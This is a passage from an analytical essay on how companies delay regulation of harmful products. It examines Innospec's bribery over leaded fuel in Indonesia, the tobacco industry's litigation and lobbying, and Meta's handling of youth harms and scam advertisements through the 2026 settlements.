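Indonesia was one of the largest of them. The Jakarta Post (2010) reported that the country first planned to go lead-free in 1999 but did so only in 2006. Peeples, in *Corrupt Executives Sent To Prison For Pumping Toxic Leaded Fuel Overseas*, quotes a November 2006 e-mail in which an Innospec executive gave the planned date as 2000 and added that sales to Indonesia since then had brought in $277 million.

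Innospec sold through an Indonesian agent, who earned a commission and used part of it to bribe officials, according to a civil complaint by the SEC (2010), the US stock market regulator. The SEC alleged that in 2000 and 2001 the company agreed to pay one senior official $40 for every ton that Indonesia bought above 4,000 tons a year, and $50 for every ton above 5,000. Innospec recorded one of the payments as legal fees. In May 2004 one of the agent's employees wrote that the agent was working hard to stop officials from switching to unleaded fuel the following January, and "might need some extra money to support the Lead Defense activities".

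According to the SEC, Innospec paid about $2.9 million in bribes in Indonesia linked to contracts that earned $21.5 million in profit. That is about 13 cents in bribes for each dollar of profit, and the company could have afforded much more. Indonesia switched to unleaded fuel anyway, so the delay probably didn't end for lack of money. Bribery depends on particular people staying in their jobs, and in August 2004 an Innospec director reported that the state oil company, Pertamina, had an entirely new board. If a firm can afford more bribes but can't find anyone able to provide more delay in return, another year's profits add little, and loop gain is low.

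Innospec paid to keep a rival product out of Iraq. The SEC alleged that the company gave its agent $155,000 to make sure that the competing additive failed a field test in 2006, and that the agent later boasted of the failure. The judge who sentenced the executives found only that sabotage had been the intention.

### How much Innospec paid, and what it cost

The Court of Appeal's *Serious Fraud Office v Papachristos & Anor* (2014) puts Innospec's sales to Indonesia in the period at issue at just over $170 million and its agents' commissions at just over $11.7 million. An unknown share of the commissions went on bribes, and estimates vary widely. The SEC's figure was $2.88 million, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Innospec Inc. Pleads Guilty to FCPA Charges and Defrauding the United Nations* records that the company acknowledged about $2.9 million. The Independent's *British chemical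 firm Innospec fined for Indonesia bribes* put the corrupt payments at more than $8.5 million. The highest total, up to $17 million, was heard in a London court and reported in The Guardian's *Businessmen used bribes to earn toxic chemical sales, court told* (2014). That is more than all the commissions in the Court of Appeal's account, so if it is right it must include other payments or other years. The widely reported figure of $9.2 million is the SEC's total for bribes paid or promised in Indonesia and Iraq together.

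Innospec pleaded guilty in 2010 and agreed to pay $40.2 million to British and American authorities, including a British fine of $12.7 million for the Indonesian bribes. A small part of the total was for breaking the US embargo on Cuba. Lord Justice Thomas, the sentencing judge, called the British fine "wholly inadequate". FCPA Professor's *Lord Justice Thomas's Innospec Sentencing Remarks* (2010) recounts that prosecutors had agreed that penalties might exceed $400 million in the United States and $150 million in Britain, but accepted less because they did not want to drive the company out of business.

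The company also spent more than $32 million on its internal investigation and on cooperating with the authorities. Together with the settlement, that exceeds the $60 million profit that the SEC attributed to the tainted contracts in both countries. But if Innospec earned the same 44% margin on all $277 million of its Indonesian sales, the missed deadline brought it about $120 million in profit there alone, so the delay as a whole may have been profitable even after the settlement and investigation expenses.

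In 2014 Judge Andrew Goymer sentenced Innospec's former chief executive, Dennis Kerrison, to four years in prison, which the Court of Appeal reduced to three. Goymer observed that human minds make a company's decisions. Kerrison's successor, Paul Jennings, received two years, and Miltiades Papachristos, a regional sales director, received eighteen months. David Turner, a sales and marketing director who had testified for the prosecution, received a suspended sentence of sixteen months. According to the Serious Fraud Office's *Innospec Ltd*, Indonesian courts later sentenced a former Pertamina director to five years for taking bribes and Innospec's agent to three years for paying them.

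### The finding that bribes caused delay

*Supersize me* (Vitou and Kovalevsky, 2014), a legal blog post, quotes Goymer as saying that the delay in introducing unleaded fuel "was a direct consequence of the actions of the company". Thomas had already found that the bribes were meant in large part to delay the phase-out, not merely to win contracts. Very few sources on any harmful product link payments to a later correction date so directly.

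Goymer made this finding when passing sentence, however, and the jury did not have to decide the point, because conspiring to pay bribes is a crime whether or not the bribes work. On appeal, Kerrison's lawyers argued that much of the trouble was Indonesia's inability to upgrade its refineries. The Court of Appeal called that question "essentially irrelevant". That is reasonable when deciding guilt, but it means the court did not weigh the refineries against the bribes as causes of delay. Goymer also accepted that no country could make the switch overnight, but treated this as a mere excuse for the corruption. Neither court estimated how many of the six or seven years the bribes accounted for.

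The finding also doesn't show that legal lobbying has the same effect. In Indonesia, a few officials at a ministry and a state oil company could ensure that orders continued, and they dealt with Innospec in secret. Ethyl had to persuade a federal agency, the White House and the courts, largely in public and against organised opponents, and it lost about four years after the EPA's first proposal. But its earlier funding of research was also legal, and went almost unopposed for four decades. That funding may have delayed correction far longer than Innospec's bribes did, although no court has had to decide whether it did.

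## Tobacco: internal documents and decades of litigation

The tobacco companies paid for research for much the same reason as Ethyl. In their case a federal judge examined the funding in detail, though the charge was fraud, not delay. The companies also left millions of internal documents. Several of the rules they fought have exact dates, so we can separate the time taken by lawsuits from the time taken by slow agencies.

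### How the papers became public

The first large batch of internal documents leaked in 1994, when an anonymous sender mailed several thousand pages from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson to a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. Lawsuits then brought out far more. After the major companies settled with 46 state attorneys general in 1998, more than 40 million pages became public (Apollonio and Bero, 2007, *The Creation of Industry Front Groups*). The university opened a searchable archive in 2002, and more than 1,000 scholarly publications, government reports and news articles have drawn on it.

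The US government sued nine cigarette manufacturers and two trade organisations in September 1999 under a racketeering law that Congress wrote mainly for organised crime. Judge Gladys Kessler held a nine-month trial, heard 84 witnesses in person, admitted nearly 14,000 exhibits and issued more than 4,000 findings of fact in August 2006. The companies appealed on points of law, but their lawyer told the appeals court that they had not challenged any of the findings, according to the Justice Department's Supreme Court brief, *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*. This makes the findings stronger evidence than one researcher's reading of the archive, because the companies had the means and motive to dispute them.

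### Research, front groups and the Tobacco Institute

Kessler dated the scheme to 1953, when the presidents of five rival companies met to plan a joint response to fears about smoking and health. In January 1954 the industry published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in newspapers across the country. In it, the companies promised objective research and said they believed their products were not injurious to health, although they had already documented many carcinogens in smoke. For more than forty years they maintained that the link with lung cancer was an open question. A senior Philip Morris executive later explained that the doubt gave smokers "a psychological crutch and a self-rationale to continue smoking".

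To sustain the doubt, the companies jointly paid for research programmes that their lawyers directed, then cited the results as the work of disinterested scientists. British American Tobacco described the aim of one international industry committee as "throwing up a smoke screen". Indoor Air International presented itself as a learned society, but two tobacco companies funded it and an industry law firm ran it, with all the bills going through the law firm to hide the connection. The pattern may have continued with newer products. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* (Gannon, Bach and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of 94 publications on e-cigarettes, in which about 95% of the studies without a financial conflict of interest found potential harm, compared with 8% of those with tobacco funding.

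Industry-funded doubt can raise profits by keeping customers buying and by giving officials a reason to wait. Only the second effect is part of the loop between profits and political power. Kessler's findings mostly concern the first, because the offence was defrauding consumers.

The Tobacco Institute spoke for the industry for four decades, denying that smoking caused disease and trying to discredit scientists who said it did. The companies paid it more than $600 million in total, or about $15 million a year. In 2019, the largest companies spent $8.2 billion on advertising in the United States. Inflation explains part of the gap, but the companies could clearly have paid for public denial many times over, as Google could for its lobbying.

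Kessler did not accept all of the government's case. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported that she found the government had failed to prove that the companies deliberately chose not to sell less hazardous cigarettes.

### The "policy dystopia" model

Lobbying plays a small part in the judgment, because American law protects honest attempts to persuade the government. *The Policy Dystopia Model* (Ulucanlar, Fooks and Gilmore, 2016) gives the fullest account of the tobacco industry's lobbying. It analyses 65 papers on the industry's resistance to taxes and marketing rules, and divides the industry's methods into arguments and actions.

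The industry argues against proposed policies by exaggerating their costs and playing down their benefits, so that each policy looks like the start of a dysfunctional future. It claims that a higher cigarette tax will ruin shopkeepers, enrich smugglers and punish the poor without reducing smoking. Companies preferred other people to make these arguments. In a 1989 document, Philip Morris planned to talk "in a variety of voices", including those of independent scientists, businessmen and smokers.

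The actions fall into five groups.

| Action | Example |
|---|---|
| Building coalitions | Recruiting shopkeepers, trade unions and women's groups, or inventing citizens' groups |
| Managing information | Dropping a proposed study of children's views on smoking because the results might be unwelcome |
| Direct involvement in policymaking | Having friendly legislators send a bill to a committee that will kill it |
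| Litigation | Suing, or threatening to, in order to raise the expected cost of a rule |
| Illicit trade | Running smuggling networks in Canada, then using the smuggling problem to get a tax increase reversed |

The tobacco industry first tries to defeat a policy. If that fails, it tries to delay or weaken it. The industry also tries to make future rules harder to pass, and preemption is the main example. In the 1980s and 1990s, state laws stopped cities and counties from passing their own strong tobacco rules. Victor Crawford, a Maryland state senator who became a Tobacco Institute lobbyist, said in 1995 that the industry could never win at the local level, so it made preemption its first priority. In 1994, Philip Morris also tried to change Colorado law to make it harder for citizens to put tobacco measures on the ballot.

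The industry often lost in court, but it also used legal arguments in lobbying. Ulucanlar and colleagues quote a British American Tobacco document that recommended lobbying with trade-law arguments even when they were "not conclusive in themselves". In Canada in 1993, companies invoked trade agreements to delay large warnings on cigarette packs by eleven months.

The model classifies the tactics but does not estimate how often they succeeded. Most of the papers come from rich countries, and researchers are more likely to write about a dramatic fight than a bill that passed easily.

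### Get Government Off Our Back

One campaign in 1994 and 1995 used most of these tools. In February 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced plans to regulate tobacco as a drug. Two months later the federal workplace safety agency proposed an indoor air rule that would have restricted smoking at work. The cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds responded with a newspaper advertisement in which a smoker standing by a pickup truck said he wanted the government off his back. In October the company's public relations firm, Mongoven, Biscoe and Duchin, proposed a coalition called Get Government Off Our Back.

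The coalition's first members were mostly tobacco growers and distributors in North Carolina. By early 1995 it had a national list of 39 organisations with no obvious connection to tobacco, though at least 18 had received tobacco money and three more were offshoots of groups that had. It described itself as a grass-roots movement and never mentioned R.J. Reynolds. It held rallies in twelve states in March 1995, and several state legislators signed its resolution against new regulation. The US House of Representatives had passed a freeze on new federal rules that February, in almost the same words as the resolution. Apollonio and Bero found no evidence on whether the match was deliberate.

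The dates only partly support their claim that the campaign was "an unqualified success" that helped to derail both proposals. By the start of 1996, R.J. Reynolds's internal reports had almost stopped mentioning the coalition. The workplace agency did not withdraw its proposal until December 2001, nearly six years later. The agency had also received more than 115,000 comments, most of them solicited by the industry, so the coalition was only one source of pressure.

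The FDA issued its rule in August 1996, with limits on advertising and on sales to minors, but a lawsuit stopped it. In March 2000 the Supreme Court held that Congress had not given the agency authority over tobacco, and Congress did not grant that authority until June 2009. Almost thirteen years passed between the rule and the new law, about three and a half of them in litigation and more than nine in waiting for Congress to act.

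### Selection, effort and effect

A defender of the industry could object that lawyers and researchers have searched the archive for wrongdoing, and that a plan to cause delay does not prove that delay occurred. The trial partly answers the objection about selection, because the companies could submit any innocent documents they had. Some of the selection also favoured the companies. Kessler wrote in her introduction to the judgment, reproduced in Clear The Air's *Findings from United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), that industry lawyers devised policies for destroying documents and made baseless claims of attorney-client privilege.

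The complaint about effect is harder to answer because fraud law punishes a scheme whether or not it succeeds, as the D.C. Circuit explained when it upheld most of Kessler's judgment in *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2009). The government did not have to prove that anybody acted on a false statement, let alone that Congress or an agency acted later than it otherwise would have.

The papers are also weak evidence of success, because a public relations firm has a reason to exaggerate its results to a client. In April 1995 the firm Mongoven, Biscoe and Duchin advised R.J. Reynolds to expand the coalition that the company was paying it to run. Apollonio and Bero admit that their sources leave the coalition's influence uncertain, but they infer from the company's large commitment that it had some value. That inference is weak, since a company with enough at stake can have good reason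 to fund an effort that will probably fail.

Court orders and federal rules offer better evidence of delay, because they come with a date on which something should have happened.

### Seventeen years to put up a sign

The biggest financial threat to the companies was disgorgement, the forfeiture of past profits, for which the government sought $280 billion. In February 2005, during the trial, the appeals court ruled two to one that the racketeering law allows only remedies that prevent future violations. Kessler therefore could not order the companies to give up their profits from the previous fifty years. The same reasoning ruled out a programme to help smokers quit, for which the government had already cut its request from $130 billion to $10 billion.

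In August 2006 she did order the companies to publish corrective statements about the dangers of smoking, the addictiveness of nicotine and the false promise of "light" cigarettes. The statements first appeared in newspapers and on television on 26 November 2017, more than eleven years later. The dates in the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Timeline* allow a rough division of that time:

- The first appeals lasted almost four years, until the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2010.
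- The next two years and five months went on a company attempt to cancel the remedies, which failed, and on settling the text.
- Another year and a half passed before Kessler issued detailed instructions for publication.
- Company appeals over the wording took almost three years, from June 2014 to April 2017.
- The final arrangements took seven months.

The two long rounds of appeals account for about 60% of the wait. The companies' share is slightly smaller, because the government and several health groups also appealed in the first round, to ask for tougher remedies. The companies won very little in the second round. The court deleted a sentence saying they had "deliberately deceived the American public" and the words "Here is the truth".

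Signs in shops took longer still. The Justice Department's *Court Issues Order Requiring Cigarette Companies to Post Corrective Statements* announced the order for them in December 2022. The companies had until the end of September 2023, seventeen years after the judgment, to put the signs up in about 200,000 shops. Some of the delay was over the rights of the shopkeepers, who had not been defendants.

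The statements were only a partial correction, since cigarettes stayed on sale. They also didn't reach everyone. The American Cancer Society's *Advances in Tobacco Control* reports a 2018 survey in which half of current smokers recalled seeing them in newspapers or on television. Nobody has shown how many people would have quit if the statements had come out in 2006.

### Graphic warnings

In a June 2009 law, Congress gave the FDA power over tobacco, wrote nine new health warnings for cigarette packs, and told the agency to add colour pictures within two years. The FDA issued a rule on time. Tobacco companies sued, an appeals court struck the rule down on free-speech grounds in August 2012, and the government decided in March 2013 to start again. The second rule took seven years, and the agency finished it only after health groups sued and a judge set a deadline.

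The FDA issued that rule in March 2020, and manufacturers challenged it the next month, according to Hughes Hubbard's *Fifth Circuit Upholds Delay of FDA's Graphic Cigarette Warning Rule*. The warnings were due on 18 June 2021, but Convenience Store News' *Judge Delays Enforcement of New Cigarette Graphic Warnings* reports that the date was pushed back several times after companies asked for more time. Raymond reported for Reuters that Judge Campbell Barker in Texas blocked the rule in 2022 on free-speech grounds, the Fifth Circuit appeals court reversed him in March 2024, and the Supreme Court declined to step in that November. The companies still had other arguments, and in January 2025 Barker blocked the rule again, this time because the FDA had probably exceeded its powers. His order covered every company, including those that had not sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cigarette Makers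 Win Halt to Enforcement of FDA Labeling Rule* (2025).

The problem was that Congress had written nine warnings and the FDA required eleven. Judge Willett (2026) upheld Barker's order for the Fifth Circuit on 18 August 2026, writing that Congress had been precise and the agency "treated that precision as optional". The court would not save the rule by striking out two warnings, because the FDA had never said which nine it would keep.

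In a separate case, a federal court in Georgia had already thrown out the whole rule because the FDA failed to disclose data behind it. The government has appealed, and Mealey's *Government Says Vacatur Of Tobacco Graphic Warnings Rule Was Improper* (2026) reports its argument that the agency did not have to release the raw data. For now, no graphic warnings are required in the United States, according to Regulatory Oversight's *Fifth Circuit Affirms Postponement of FDA's Cigarette Graphic Health Warning Rule* (2026).

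| Period | Length | Main use of the time |
|---|---|---|
| June 2009 to June 2011 | 2 years | FDA writes the first rule, within the deadline |
| June 2011 to March 2013 | 1 year 9 months | Company lawsuit against the first rule |
| March 2013 to March 2020 | 7 years | FDA writes the second rule |
| March 2020 to June 2021 | 1 year 3 months | Notice that the rule gave to manufacturers |
| June 2021 to August 2026 | 5 years 2 months | Company lawsuits against the second rule |

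The lawsuits and the FDA's rewriting of the rule each took about seven years. But the second rule was necessary only because the companies had defeated the first. If a rewrite should have taken two years, as the original did, the lawsuits also account for two of the FDA's seven years, and the agency wasted the other five. The FDA also made the later lawsuits easier to win. A rule with nine warnings and full disclosure of the data might have survived, in which case the companies' money would have delayed the warnings much less. Well-funded opponents are good at finding such mistakes, so a careless agency raises loop gain.

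### The menthol ban

Most of the delay to the proposed ban on menthol cigarettes happened inside the government. The 2009 law banned other flavours in cigarettes but left menthol to the FDA. In March 2011 the agency's advisory committee concluded that removing menthol cigarettes would benefit public health. Two manufacturers sued over alleged conflicts of interest on the committee, and the case lasted until 2016. The FDA did not propose a ban until April 2022, eleven years after the committee's report. It sent a final version to the White House in October 2023. Six months later the health secretary said the decision would need significantly more time. The new Trump administration withdrew the rule in January 2025, so the companies never had to challenge a final ban in court.

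A subsidiary of Reynolds American, which makes Newport, the leading menthol brand, gave about $10 million to the main super PAC supporting Donald Trump in the 2024 election. The Trump administration withdrew the proposed menthol ban within weeks of the inauguration, but the donation can't explain why the Biden administration had already let the rule stall. Biden's officials were worried about the ban's electoral effects, because most Black smokers choose menthol and some civil rights groups opposed the ban. Trump might also have withdrawn the rule without the donation, since his administration dropped many of its predecessor's unfinished rules. Researchers need many cases to test whether money changes such decisions, so they use statistics on votes and contributions.

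### The 1998 settlement

The settlement with the states cost the companies far more than any fine. The states had sued to recover what they spent treating sick smokers, and the companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over the first 25 years, with yearly payments continuing after that. The companies also accepted limits on marketing and closed the Tobacco Institute. The appeals court in the racketeering case later upheld a finding that the companies began evading the limits almost immediately.

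Much of the settlement money came from smokers, because the largest companies raised their prices by 45 cents a pack as soon as they signed. In that respect the settlement worked like a tax, and the higher price discouraged smoking.

The payments also gave the states an interest in future sales. Each year's payment rises with inflation and falls when cigarette shipments fall, so a 10% drop in shipments cuts it by nearly 10%. Some states sold bonds backed by future payments, and then needed people to keep smoking in order to repay investors.

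This interest became visible in 2003, when an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers about "light" cigarettes. The company had to post a $12 billion bond to appeal, and it warned that it might miss its next payment to the states. More than thirty state attorneys general asked the court to reduce the bond, though most of their offices had once sued the company. The judge reduced it, and the Illinois Supreme Court later overturned the verdict.

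This feedback differs from the one in the four links because the company did not have to spend anything on lobbying to gain the states as allies. Its effect is limited, since many states raised cigarette taxes and banned smoking in workplaces after 1998 even though both measures reduce the settlement payments. A state keeps all the revenue from its own tax, while the loss from lower shipments is spread across every state in the settlement.

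### Tactics shared by six industries

The San Francisco archive now holds more than 24 million documents from the tobacco, pharmaceutical, opioid, fossil fuel, food and chemical industries. *Corporate Vectors of Chronic Disease* (Chartres, Apollonio, Bero and colleagues, *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2026) argues that all six industries have relied on the same three mechanisms: influencing science, policy and public beliefs.

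Some of the resemblance exists because the same companies owned different products. R.J. Reynolds bought the maker of Hawaiian Punch in 1963 and turned the punch, a cocktail mixer, into a children's drink with a cartoon mascot. After Philip Morris bought General Foods in 1985, it put tobacco executives in charge of finding "synergies", and the business developed 36 child-tested flavours of Kool-Aid. Industries also share law firms and public relations firms. The six industries are therefore not independent examples of the same tactics.

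The paper's longest timeline is for the chemical industry. By 1961 a DuPont toxicologist knew that the company's fluorinated chemicals could enlarge the livers of rats at low doses. DuPont and another manufacturer, 3M, suppressed internal studies for more than twenty years, and the two best-known chemicals did not leave the American market until 2002 and 2015. This secrecy postpones the start of the correction lag, so a study that measures only the time from public evidence to regulation will miss the delay it causes.

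Chartres and colleagues also describe a clear victory for the tobacco industry over the Environmental Protection Agency, which had proposed a much lower limit on phosphine, a poisonous gas that kills insects in stored tobacco. The industry formed a lobbying group, which pressed Congress and hired a former agency scientist to write an article playing down the risk. The agency abandoned the proposed limit. The sequence is consistent with successful lobbying, but the agency might have dropped the limit for other reasons.

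Chartres and colleagues say research on tobacco documents helped bring about tax increases, smoke-free laws and an international tobacco treaty. If they are right, the lawsuits that exposed the documents also strengthened the companies' opponents for decades. But the archive covers industries whose documents came out through litigation, whistleblowers or freedom-of-information requests, so we cannot tell from it how often a harmful industry avoids such tactics or uses them undetected.

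## Social media: disclosed documents, lobbying and trials

Researchers still disagree about how much social media harms young people, whereas scientists had agreed for decades that smoking kills by the time tobacco companies went to court over picture warnings. A slow response to social media could therefore reflect honest doubt as well as company money. Most of the evidence concerns Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and was called Facebook until October 2021.

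### What researchers agree on

Some harms are undisputed. Criminals use the platforms to obtain sexual images of teenagers and then blackmail them. Teenagers who use the platforms heavily report more depression and anxiety on average. The US Surgeon General warned in 2023 that those who spend more than three hours a day on social media face about twice the risk of poor mental health.

The disagreement is about whether social media causes teenagers' unhappiness. Unhappy teenagers may go online more, which would produce a link even if the apps did no damage. In 2019 the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. That average could hide serious harm to a minority, and it covers television and computers as well as social media.

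The economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin were better able to isolate cause because Facebook spread to American colleges one group at a time from 2004. They compared students who already had it with students who did not, and found that mental health worsened where it arrived. Those were college students using an early version of the site, so the finding may not apply to thirteen-year-olds watching short videos. A committee of the US National Academies reviewed the research in 2023 and concluded that it did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population.

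Meta takes a similar view. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, told the Senate in January 2024 that existing research had not shown a causal link between social media and worse mental health in young people. This fairly summarized the National Academies' conclusion, although Meta has data that outside researchers can't see.

### The 2021 disclosures

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave thousands of internal pages, including research on teenagers and Instagram, to the Wall Street Journal and American regulators. *Kids online safety act parent advocates* (techyes, 2024) reports that 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. The company answered that the research showed its commitment to understanding difficult issues. It also pointed out that on eleven of the twelve problems in the survey, including loneliness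 and anxiety, more of the girls who were struggling said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

Surveys like this can't establish cause, because people often misjudge what makes them unhappy. The papers are better evidence that managers received a warning and kept it from the public.

Later court filings by American school districts describe a 2020 Meta project that was closer to an experiment. According to the filings, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and Meta ended the project without publishing the results. The company said it stopped because the method was flawed. That is possible, since people who expect a break to help may say that it did, but outside scientists could have judged the method themselves if Meta had published the study. Unpublished research can postpone the start of the correction lag, as with DuPont's studies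 of fluorinated chemicals.

### Scam advertisements and expected penalties

The clearest comparison of profit with the cost of correction concerns fraud, an undisputed harm. In late 2024, Meta projected that advertisements for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, according to internal documents that Reuters obtained and reported on in November 2025. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the article.

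Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam advertisements that carried a "higher legal risk", such as those falsely claiming to represent a famous brand. It expected fines of up to $1 billion, an amount these advertisements would bring in within about seven weeks. According to one document, the revenue almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement over scam advertising, and the company's leaders had decided to act only when regulators were about to.

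Other documents describe a limit on how much revenue Meta would give up. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted advertisers could not take actions costing more than 0.15% of revenue, or about $135 million. That is less than 4% of the half-year income from the riskier scam advertisements, and the limit also included revenue lost by mistakenly blocking honest advertisers. Meta banned an advertiser only if its software calculated at least a 95% chance of fraud. It charged suspected advertisers below that threshold higher prices, which discouraged some of them but also earned Meta more from those who stayed.

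Meta disputed much of this. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but declined to give a corrected number. Stone also said that the 0.15% was a revenue projection and not a hard limit, that Meta had no policy of waiting for regulators, and that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in eighteen months. The documents include plans to cut the share of revenue from scams and other prohibited advertising from 10.1% in 2024 to 5.8% in 2027.

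Those targets are consistent with Meta wanting to reduce fraud, but slowly. Its experience in China suggests that it could have moved faster. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut banned material's share of Chinese advertising revenue from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said the team had always been temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

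These amounts are revenue, not profit, and the documents compare revenue with fines, not with lobbying costs. They therefore support the claim that delay was valuable to Meta, but not the claim that Meta paid politicians for it. They also suggest that raising the yearly chance of correction could be a remedy. Executives presented Zuckerberg with a plan to concentrate on countries where they feared regulation soon, so a higher chance of correction apparently changed the company's behaviour before any regulator acted.

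### Lobbying, lawsuits and super PACs

According to disclosure filings, Meta spent about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024 and $26 million in 2025. Its revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, so that year's lobbying cost little more than an hour's revenue. Meta could have afforded far more, as Google could a decade earlier. These totals cover all of Meta's federal lobbying, including on taxes, privacy and competition law.

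Election spending has grown faster. In 2025 Meta set up super PACs to support candidates for state office, one for California and another for the rest of the country. By February 2026 it had committed $65 million to them, about two and a half times its yearly federal lobbying. Their main stated purpose is to elect politicians friendly to the AI industry, though the national group also favours leaving parents in charge of children's use of apps. State politics matters to Meta because states have passed most of the American laws on children and social media, and state attorneys general have brought the largest lawsuits.

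Companies have challenged many of those laws through NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google. In 2022 California passed a law requiring online services to consider children's safety in their designs. It was due to take effect in July 2024, but NetChoice sued, and a federal judge blocked it in September 2023 and again in March 2025. NetChoice also won orders against age-check laws in Arkansas and Ohio. It has lost some rulings too. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce an age-check law while the case continued, even though Justice Kavanaugh thought the law was probably unconstitutional.

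Another California law restricts feeds that recommend posts to minors based on their past behaviour. In September 2025, an appeals court upheld most of it and ruled that NetChoice could not bring part of the challenge on its members' behalf. Two months later, Meta sued California's attorney general in its own name, filing a *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025).

These suits are the best evidence that company money has delayed correction, because each order blocked a law that would otherwise have taken effect on a known date. But judges issued the orders because they thought the laws probably violated free speech rights. If the judges were right, the companies paid to enforce a constitutional limit, and a poorer industry with the same legal argument might also have won.

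### The Kids Online Safety Act

The main federal bill, the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), grew out of Haugen's disclosures. Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it after months of hearings. Its central provision, a "duty of care", would require platforms to take steps to prevent certain harms to minors.

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| February 2022 | Blackburn and Blumenthal introduce KOSA |
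| July 2024 | The Senate passes it by 91 votes to 3 |
| End of 2024 | It dies in the House of Representatives without a vote |
| November 2025 | A House subcommittee releases a version without the duty of care |
| 29 June 2026 | The House passes that version in a larger package, the KIDS Act |
| 5 August 2026 | A Senate committee approves KOSA with the duty of care |

Neither bill had become law by late November 2026, nearly five years after KOSA's introduction.

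Lobbying may not be the only reason the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) died without a House vote after winning 91 votes in the Senate. House Republican leaders said in 2024 that the bill might infringe on free expression, according to techyes' *Kids online safety act minors age verification kosa*. Groups with no financial stake in the outcome shared that concern, including the American Civil Liberties Union, which opposed the bill. Senator Ron Wyden, one of the three who voted against it, worried that officials could use it to suppress information about abortion or gay and transgender people. In a June 2026 post under Techdirt's *kosa* tag, Joe Mullin argued that the KIDS Act would push services to check the age of every user, including adults.

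The Senate and House versions differ in a way that suits the companies. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) lists eating disorders, compulsive use, depression and anxiety among the harms in the Senate bill. The House bill instead requires "reasonable" policies against threats of violence, sexual exploitation, drugs, gambling and financial deception. It therefore leaves out the harms that come most directly from the product's design. The science on those harms is also the least settled, and a law covering them would be the most likely to restrict legal speech.

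NetChoice called the House bill "a real effort to improve" on the Senate's, but said it would still fail in court. An industry source told Roll Call that companies are more familiar with a "reasonable" standard than with a duty of care. Zuckerberg had visited the office of the Senate majority leader in March 2026, though what they discussed isn't public. Blumenthal feared lobbyists would exploit the differences between the two bills. So companies had access to the people deciding, and the House moved in the direction they preferred. But fifteen children's and medical groups also supported the House package, and some companies, including Microsoft and Snap, had endorsed the stronger Senate bill.

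A third cause of delay was Blackburn's negotiation with the White House over a package that would combine child safety with preemption of some state AI laws. This had little to do with lobbying on KOSA or with free speech. Any serious attempt at preemption would need child-safety measures to have a chance of passing, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). KOSA's popularity thus gave others a reason to attach their own aims to it, and senators such as Maria Cantwell objected to the combination.

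Nobody has measured how much of the five years is due to each cause. The free-speech objection would probably have slowed the bill even if Meta had spent nothing. Companies may have made the objection more effective by paying for the lawsuits that showed House members how such laws fare in court.

### Verdicts and settlements in 2026

The courts moved faster than Congress. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety on its platforms. A Los Angeles jury then found Meta and YouTube liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child, and awarded her $6 million. The trial judge refused to overturn the award, as Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reported. Both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark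 jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) and *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

A $6 million verdict is trivial to Meta, but EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) reports thousands of similar suits by individuals and school districts. Three thousand such verdicts would cost $18 billion. In May Meta settled the first school-district case before it reached a jury, as YouTube, Snap and TikTok had already done, according to Reuters' *Meta settles first US case over school costs* (2026).

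The largest case came from 29 states, which sued Meta in 2023. The trial of four states' claims began in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified that the company consistently put profits before safety. Meta said in a court filing that the penalties could reach $1.4 trillion. Legal experts considered that figure unlikely, if not impossible, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026). Eight days into the trial, Meta settled with 51 attorneys general, and the judge approved the deal with the 29 states the same day (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*).

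Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if rivals adopt comparable protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). The often-quoted total of $18 billion includes a separate agreement with Texas, as AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) explains. The guaranteed $12.1 billion averages $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue. If Meta pays in equal instalments, that sum is worth about $9.3 billion today at a 5% discount rate.

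The product changes may matter more than the money. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main ones for users under 18:

- a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift
- a default block between midnight and 6 a.m.
- no notifications during school hours or at night, by default
- no display of the number of likes
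- an option to turn off personalised recommendations
- an independent auditor who can report concerns to the attorneys general

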